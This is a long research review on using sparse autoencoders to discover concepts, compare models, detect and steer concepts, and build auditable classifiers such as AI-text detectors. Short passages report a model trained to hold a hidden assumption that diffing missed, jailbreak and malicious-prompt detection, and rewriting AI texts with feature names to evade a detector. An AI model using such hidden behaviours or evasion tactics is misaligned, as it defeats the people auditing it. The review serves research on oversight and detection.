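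Compared with nine other models, Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often and invited further conversation 46 points more often. LLaVA-Next, which developers made by training the text model Vicuna to handle images, included stray words such as "everybody" or "nobody" in its responses 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna did. Few people would have thought to test for this difference. Jiang and colleagues also found that mathematics prompts in a special format were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the training data of another model, Tulu 3. The trained model had learned to produce the phrase in response to such prompts.

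Jiang and colleagues also had language models propose differences directly from pairs of responses. The SAE hypotheses described larger differences on average, and generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much.

A later comparison was less favourable. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the method that uses only language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a program clusters similar differences, and Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis. Kempf and colleagues also replaced the measure of success. For each hypothesis, let the frequency be the share of held-out pairs to which it applies, and the accuracy the share of those in which the expected model shows the behaviour more. A measure similar to the one Jiang and colleagues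 used is then

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A behaviour that applies to 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model gets the same score, 0.10, as one that applies to every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, although these are very different findings.

When frequency and accuracy were measured separately, the SAE method and the improved method performed about equally well in three experiments, but they found different things. In one experiment, Kempf and colleagues compared a model trained to give risky financial advice with the original. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the method without an SAE found that the trained model's responses were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. That hypothesis applied to 83% of held-out pairs and was right in 94% of those, so the SAE method had missed one of the most obvious differences.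 In another experiment, on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer version used more tables, though the SAE method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE method explicitly reported that the newer version used more mathematical notation, which was also correct.

(Features of text embeddings may do better on length. In the preference data, features related to length appeared when Movva and colleagues did not control for it.)

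SAE features can also replace words in a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of themes. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, count how often each feature is strongly active in a document and give these counts to standard topic models. Their example is Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America". An ordinary topic model assigned it a religious theme and two broad poetic ones. The version with SAE features also assigned it a religious theme, along with one about history and civic life and one about race and cultural identity. Across eight collections, the new models matched or beat the usual ones on measures of coherence, and their topics did better when judged by a language model. Zheng and colleagues did not test the new models against topic models that rely entirely on a language model, because of the cost.

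### Stronger models and agents

Better models might close the gap in the 2025 comparisons, which used language models that are now old. HypoGeniC was also at a disadvantage because it used its default model, GPT-4o-mini, to write hypotheses, while the stronger GPT-4o named the SAE features.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* provides some evidence that language models miss such concepts when they read only a sample of the texts. In its test with planted subtopics of congressional bills, GPT-4.1 read 100 texts from each of two collections and proposed the differences directly. When social policy made up the same share of both collections, GPT-4.1 scored 0.32 for similarity to the correct answers without information about the texts' topics and 0.33 with it. An SAE with an ordinary Lasso scored 0.56, and names written from random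 texts scored 0.28. By F1, however, GPT-4.1 with the topic information did as well as the SAE (0.41 versus 0.39). Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4, or varying the number of texts between 25 and 100 per collection, made no consistent difference.

The small sample may explain why a better model helps so little. If 1% of reviews mention food poisoning, 100 random reviews include two or more such mentions only 26% of the time, and no model can detect a pattern in reviews it hasn't seen. The SAE and the Lasso search the whole collection for candidates before the language model is used.

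An agent could avoid this limit by writing code, searching the whole collection and testing its own ideas. The agent in *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) generated five hypotheses about a collection and tested them with queries. The paper distinguishes between what a language model can predict from its training alone and what emerged only after the agent had worked with the texts. To apply the same control to SAEs, an analyst could describe the Yelp data to a language model without showing it any reviews, ask for 100 hypotheses about ratings, and remove from the SAE's list everything the model had guessed. This would surely remove complaints about rude staff, and whatever remained would be more likely to be unanticipated.

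*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests how well agents recover multiple hypotheses from data. It compares its own agent, HypAgent, with eight other methods, including Claude Code. All the methods that use a language model run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the eight uses an SAE, so the study doesn't show whether an agent finds more than an SAE does, or whether searching an SAE's features would help an agent do better.

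### Estimating what every method missed

Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers only the differences a method reports, so it can't detect true differences the method misses. The other counts of significant findings have the same limitation. Each way of estimating the missed differences needs an assumption that is hard to defend.

Researchers who evaluate search engines often pool the results of several systems and treat the pool as the complete list. The preference data allow a rough version of this. In the joint regressions on five datasets, 34 SAE features and 21 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI were significant. If each is a separate concept, the pool has 55, and the SAE method found 62% of them. Its true recall would be lower, because the pool leaves out whatever both methods missed. But some of the 21 principles may be broader versions of concepts the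 SAE found, which would make its share of the pool higher than 62%. Each method also contributed only ten features per dataset.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. With n₁ and n₂ animals in the two catches and m in both, the estimate is n₁ × n₂/m. The same formula can estimate how many concepts there are to find, but it assumes that the two catches are independent. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* selected ten hypotheses about congressional speeches with each of two rules, and eight matched, which gives an estimate of about 12 or 13 concepts. This is too low, since Movva and colleagues found 33 significant concepts in speeches from the same Congress. The two rules were not independent because they chose from the same dictionary and favoured many of the same features. Comparing an SAE's concepts with a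 language model's hypotheses would be more independent, but the same language model often names the SAE's features and writes the hypotheses.

The size of the dictionary also limits recall. On Community Alignment, an SAE with 32 features yielded 24 distinct concepts with accurate names, and one with 128 yielded 72. Across the seven datasets, the larger dictionaries did not predict the votes any better, so Movva and colleagues would not have learned from predictive accuracy that the 32-feature SAE had left out so many concepts.

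An SAE can't find a concept that the embedding doesn't represent, however large its dictionary. In the preference data, the SAE features achieved 84% of the embeddings' improvement over guessing, but only 67% of the improvement of a reward model that reads the full text. By these averages, the embeddings themselves fall short of the reward model's improvement by roughly a fifth. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. If the data included these questions, an SAE might detect a preference for confident answers or numbered steps but miss the preference for correct ones.

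Using a different embedding model may not uncover many more concepts. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with an open embedding model instead of OpenAI's, they found very similar features. That makes the findings more credible, but also suggests that different embedding models may miss the same concepts.

The method can miss properties that rarely show up in the texts. Kempf and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither the SAE nor the language models found this assumption. The model never stated it in responses to 1,000 ordinary prompts, and even on the few prompts where the assumption could have mattered, it affected the responses only rarely and inconsistently.

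## Discovering unknown concepts versus detecting known ones

Some researchers have used SAEs successfully to generate hypotheses, while others have found that SAEs do worse than simple methods at detecting concepts and steering language models. Peng and colleagues argue that these findings are compatible, because SAEs did badly when the researcher had specified the concept in advance, such as "mentions dogs", and did well when the researcher was trying to discover the concept.

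Their argument has four premises.

1. Simple methods beat SAEs when the concept is known in advance.
2. Those methods are poorly suited to listing concepts that nobody has specified.
3. An SAE produces such a list, and the list is short enough to search and specific enough to be useful.
4. Once a concept is on the list, anyone can annotate texts for it and check it without the SAE.

Peng and colleagues conclude that poor results on known concepts are no reason to avoid using SAEs to discover unknown ones. Here, "unknown" means that a concept's relevance to the question isn't known in advance, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor who knows what surprise is may not realize that it predicts clicks on headlines.

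### Detection and steering with known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet is happy. They ran each text through Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and recorded the model's activations at the last token. Ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression, used these activations directly, while the SAE classifiers used up to 128 SAE features, those whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

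Kantamneni and colleagues measured what SAEs add by picking, for each task, the method that did best on validation data. When SAE classifiers were among the options, they were picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on test data was slightly worse than without them. SAEs also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

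SAE classifiers that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text beat ordinary last-token classifiers on 19.6% of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% after Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that also combined information from all tokens. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative.

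*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's names for features of two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts with each concept, including about 72 labelled texts for testing detection. Most methods steer a model by adding a direction to its internal activations while it writes. The steering score, from 0 to 2, is high only if the response includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

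| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows show how much detection depends on feature names. Each concept in the test is the name of a feature, so if the name is right, that feature should recognise texts written to match it. Using 144 labelled examples to choose the feature, rather than relying on its name, closes about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and the best method. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatically written names, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. However, choosing features with labels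 did not improve steering, and when labels were available, counting words detected the concepts about as well.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A linear classifier on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on new datasets and new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear classifier on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

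Because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority in 2025. Smith and colleagues had still found SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in their own data, such as formatting that gave away the answer, and they listed hypothesis generation among the few promising uses.

All three groups studied the internal activations of language models, so the evidence for the first premise is weaker for text embeddings. The available results for embeddings are consistent with it, though, since SAE activations predicted clicks on headlines less well than the original embeddings.

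### An SAE cannot add information

Peng and colleagues explain the poor detection results by the way SAEs work. The activations z are computed from the embedding e, and the reconstruction ê from z. For any concept C, it follows that

I(C; ê) ≤ I(C; z) ≤ I(C; e),

where I(C; e) is the mutual information between C and e, meaning how much knowing e reduces uncertainty about C. This is called the data processing inequality. One can see why it holds for classifiers without any information theory. A classifier h that uses the activations is also a classifier that uses the embedding, because h(z) = h(encoder(e)). The best classifier on embeddings therefore can't be worse than the best one on activations.

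Suppose an SAE has k = 1 and two reviews have scores of (0.9, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.1) before TopK. Both end up with the activations (0.9, 0). If a high second score indicates a billing dispute, only the embeddings distinguish the two reviews.

Peng and colleagues write that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than its source. This is true here because the SAE merges different inputs, but the inequality also allows both to hold the same amount of information. It also concerns the best possible classifier, not one an analyst could train on 100 examples. With so little data, discarding irrelevant information could help. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped to see this benefit but did not find it.

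Smith and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than classifiers trained on the original activations.

In other cases, the SAE features together preserve most of the information about a concept, but no single feature does. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. A classifier on the raw activations recognised strands, a common structure, with an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.51 for the best single SAE feature. Yet across the structural concepts tested in that part of the model, a classifier on all the features kept about 97% of the F1 obtained from the raw activations. A concept can therefore be missing from a vocabulary of named features even though the activations as a whole contain it.

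When an SAE misses a concept in real data, the concept may not have been there to find. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial data whose true features are known. Classifiers trained with labels recognised these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88.

### Other ways to list unknown concepts

Methods other than SAEs can also list unknown concepts. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, a language model that compared pairs of responses found differences between models about as well as an SAE did. The second premise, as Peng and colleagues state it, is the weaker claim that other methods are less well equipped for this, and the earlier comparisons on headlines, reviews and speeches support it.

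SAEs and language models also describe differences at different levels of abstraction. Kempf and colleagues had language models rate how abstract each hypothesis was on a scale from 1 to 5. In one comparison, a direct count showed that the newer Gemini version used tables in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%. The language model's description of this change scored 3.0, while the SAE's, which referred to pipe and hyphen characters, scored 1.33. Kempf and colleagues recommend SAEs for details such as formatting and particular tokens, and language models for broader behaviour such as tone. Their SAE features came from tokens, so features of whole-text embeddings may be less tied to punctuation.

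Even an ordinary classifier can reveal something unexpected. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but was mainly active on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space. They made the same discovery with logistic regression by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where its score was highest.

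A linear classifier learns only one direction for the whole target. If ratings depend on rude staff, long waits and food poisoning, the reviews with the most extreme classifier scores will mix all three, and someone has to separate them. An SAE provides separate features from the start.

The third premise is that an SAE produces a useful list of concepts. The list doesn't have to be complete to be useful, and it probably isn't complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Real texts may be easier or harder, but the result shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good list.

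### Does later checking make unreliable features harmless?

If a feature misses many texts that contain its concept, a detector built on it will miss them too. Peng and colleagues argue that these misses matter less for discovery, because annotations can replace the feature's activations once it has been used to identify a concept.

This holds for concepts that reach the final list, but a concept with an unreliable feature may never reach it. Suppose 5% of texts contain a concept, and a feature is active on a random 40% of those and on no others. As with a name that has low recall, the feature's separation score is nearly as high as the concept's, but the feature explains only about 39% as much of the variation in the target. The selection step may therefore choose a weaker concept with a more reliable feature instead, and later annotation would not reveal the loss.

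Checking without the SAE also requires another way to recognise the concept. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They tested all 604,185 pairings of 4,285 features with 141 later diagnoses, and 4,463 associations passed a Bonferroni correction. Of these, 74.3% reproduced among 17,224 patients at another site.

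That is strong evidence that the features predict disease. But Holland and colleagues computed the features at the new site with the same SAEs, so the result would have been the same whatever the features were named, and they had to assess the interpretations separately. Radiology reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the high-risk imaging concepts, so replacing the activations for those concepts would require annotating the scans rather than the reports.

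### Newer results on known concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that bad names had made SAEs look worse in AxBench than they are. They replaced the names with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They then checked how well each feature's activity on a post predicted each tag. Because some tags are more common than others, Jørgensen and Hansen calculated F1 as if every tag applied to only 0.1% of posts. At that frequency, even a low rate of false matches sharply reduces the score.

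With these names, steering on several forums worked about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. This supports the view that bad names explain part of the earlier failure. But the method needs labelled texts, so it can only give a feature a name that somebody has already thought of.

Other results are mixed. *HalluSAE* (2026) detected false statements by language models with only 100 SAE features and outperformed methods based on the full activations. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that SAE features for detecting malicious prompts also picked up shortcuts, patterns that identify the source dataset rather than malicious intent. Shin and Kim used named features of sentence embeddings to steer a search engine. When they switched off a feature named "Industrial Safety" in a query about safety guidelines, the top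 result fell to ninth place. They gave examples like this one but did not test whether rewording the query would have worked just as well.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results on known concepts are improving, especially where cost matters, and say they never meant to rule out such uses. Some critics may consider known-concept tasks such as steering the important ones. Peng and colleagues reply that many questions in auditing, medicine and social science are about unknown concepts, such as which details in a court hearing influence a judge's bail decision.

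In this form, the argument for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts depends little on how well they detect known ones. Better discovery methods that don't use SAEs would weaken it more. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues are a reason for caution, because the advantage of SAEs in discovery has been tested against fewer strong baselines than their supposed advantage in detection.

### Activations or annotations as inputs to a classifier

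Many practical tasks involve both known and unknown concepts. A restaurant chain that wants to flag reviews with low ratings has a known target, but may not know which concepts predict it. It could build a classifier on an SAE's concept vocabulary, using either the features' activations or new annotations of whether each named concept appears in a review. A wrong name changes the classifier's inputs only if they are annotations.

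Suppose a feature is active on billing disputes, but its name is "complains about price". Of 1,000 reviews, 200 have low ratings.

| Type of review | Reviews | Low ratings | Feature active | Name fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing dispute and complaint about price | 20 | 18 | yes | yes |
| Billing dispute only | 20 | 18 | yes | no |
| Complaint about price only | 80 | 20 | no | yes |
| Neither | 880 | 144 | no | no |

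A classifier that uses the activation predicts a 90% chance of a low rating when the feature is active and 17% when it is not. Its R-squared is 0.13, and correcting the feature's name would not change that. But the classifier's explanation is false for half of the reviews on which the feature is active. For example, when a customer writes that the restaurant charged twice for a cheap lunch, the classifier predicts a low rating and displays "complains about price" as the reason. Managers might also conclude that 90% of customers who complain about prices give low ratings, when the true figure is 38%.

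A classifier that uses annotations of the name predicts 38% for reviews that complain about price and 18% for the others. Its R-squared is only 0.02, because annotating with the wrong name loses most of the signal. But the explanation accurately describes the classifier, which raises its prediction when the annotating model labels a review as complaining about price. The model may mislabel a review, but a reader can notice the error by comparing the annotation with the text.

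The difference also matters when users correct a concept's value, which concept bottleneck models let them do. A manager who sees no complaint about price in the double-charging review would set the value to zero. This correction is sensible, but it would worsen the activation-based classifier's prediction, lowering the predicted chance of a low rating from 90% to 17% when 90% of such reviews have low ratings.

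In a task about Italy, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone auditing the classifier by its feature names would probably reject this excellent feature as irrelevant.

Annotations cost more to use than activations. At the earlier price of $3.50 for 40,000 annotations, checking a million reviews for 20 concepts would cost about $1,750, while activations need no language model beyond the one that computes the embeddings. A compromise is to predict from activations, annotate a sample, and display only the names that fit their features well.

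### A detector of AI-written text

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) chose roughly this compromise in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Schools and journals use AI-text detectors to make decisions about people, who can hardly contest a score given without reasons.

1. Gemma 2 2B reads a document, and SAEs at four of its layers compute the features' activations on each token. The detector keeps each feature's highest activation.
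2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite names each feature from ten documents. It then uses the name to guess how strongly 50 other documents activate the feature.
3. The detector drops features for which the rank correlation between the guesses and the true activation levels is below a threshold, usually 0.7.
4. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty predicts from the remaining activations whether an AI wrote the document.

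Dugan and colleagues tested existing SAEs, SAEs they had trained further on the detection data, and SAEs for a version of Gemma they had fine-tuned as a detector. The training data included texts from 41 language models. The table shows the percentage of AI texts each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. Where there are two numbers, the first is for all features and the second for features with names above the threshold.

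| Detector | Familiar data | New data (COLING) | New data (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 98.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Grammar, punctuation and other style features | 36.2 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Existing SAEs | 84.0 / 75.5 | 81.8 / 61.3 | 86.4 / 78.6 |
| Further-trained SAEs | 86.8 / 81.4 | 89.1 / 89.2 | 85.5 / 84.4 |
| SAEs on fine-tuned Gemma | 98.1 / 96.7 | 47.8 / 49.1 | 61.5 / 64.5 |

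The further-trained SAEs did much better on new data than the fine-tuned model, and removing the badly named features barely reduced their performance there. With the existing SAEs, the same filter lowered detection on the new COLING data by about 20 percentage points, so making explanations readable can reduce detection.

The SAEs may be only partly responsible for this apparent success in detecting a known concept. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the original Gemma model already represents AI-written text in a way that a linear classifier can use. A logistic regression on that model's raw activations, like the baseline of Kantamneni and colleagues, would be a better comparison than a fine-tuned network.

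The detector runs on activations, so its accuracy is not evidence that the feature names are right. To test the names, Dugan and colleagues took each active feature that contributed to a prediction and asked Gemini to rewrite the document, removing only the property in the feature's name. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the feature's calculated contribution. With the filtered features, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 on the more varied COLING texts. For the existing SAEs on COLING, the score moved in the expected direction for only 60% of the filtered features.

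In another test, Gemini rewrote AI texts to make them seem human. Generic instructions to do so rarely fooled the detectors. When Gemini saw the active features' names and revised each text three times, 60% to 100% of the predictions changed to "human". The names must therefore convey much of what the detectors respond to, which also makes them useful to anyone who wants to evade detection. (Part of the improvement may come from the repeated attempts, since the generic prompts had only one.)

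A name can score highly and still be too broad. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn names into search patterns and compared the matches with where the features were active. About half of the names were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a feature might be active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the test documents, the name "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. An instructor relying on an overly broad name could tell a student that the word "potential" counted against an essay when the detector responds to that word only in some contexts.

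When a name refers to a specific word, annotation may not need a language model. A program can search for the word "thorough", one of the detector's strongest signs that Llama wrote a review, and use the result as the classifier's input. The explanation would then be exactly true, and the analyst could measure how much accuracy the classifier loses.

The names were also useful for discovery. Every trained detector was almost perfect on the peer reviews, which made Dugan and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too easy. The features' names showed why. One feature, named for colons after bold section headings, was active on over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. It is debatable whether a detector should rely on such a habit, which may be a real trait of the model or an accident of how someone prompted it. A person has to decide, and the names help them notice that a decision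 is needed.

### Other classifiers built on SAE features

According to Dugan and colleagues, most earlier classifiers of this kind used every feature, including those with several meanings or no accurate name. One earlier project removed a fixed number of the least interpretable features, but this doesn't ensure that the rest are interpretable.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) builds the target into the dictionary. It trains an SAE together with a classifier that must reproduce a language model's decisions from a small subset of the features. The training loss is

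L = λ₁L_SAE + λ₂L_class + λ₃L_sparse,

where L_SAE measures the reconstruction error, L_class the classifier's disagreement with the language model, and L_sparse penalises features in the subset that are active on too many texts. The weights λ set the balance between the three. This concentrates the relevant information in a few features, which suits someone who wants to explain one model's decisions. The features are less suited to exploring a collection, because the target has already influenced which concepts the SAE learns. They also explain why the language model assigned a class, not whether that class is correct.

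*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves the original classifier in place. Its tool, SAEfarer, trains an SAE on the classifier's internal activations and ranks the features by the predictions and errors on texts that activate them. In the paper's example, the classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business and technology, and the SAE has 6,144 features. A user who finds a feature linked to many errors can read the words that activate it, in context, to work out what it detects. A wrong name would waste some of the user's time, but it could not change a prediction, and the user could correct it by checking the examples.
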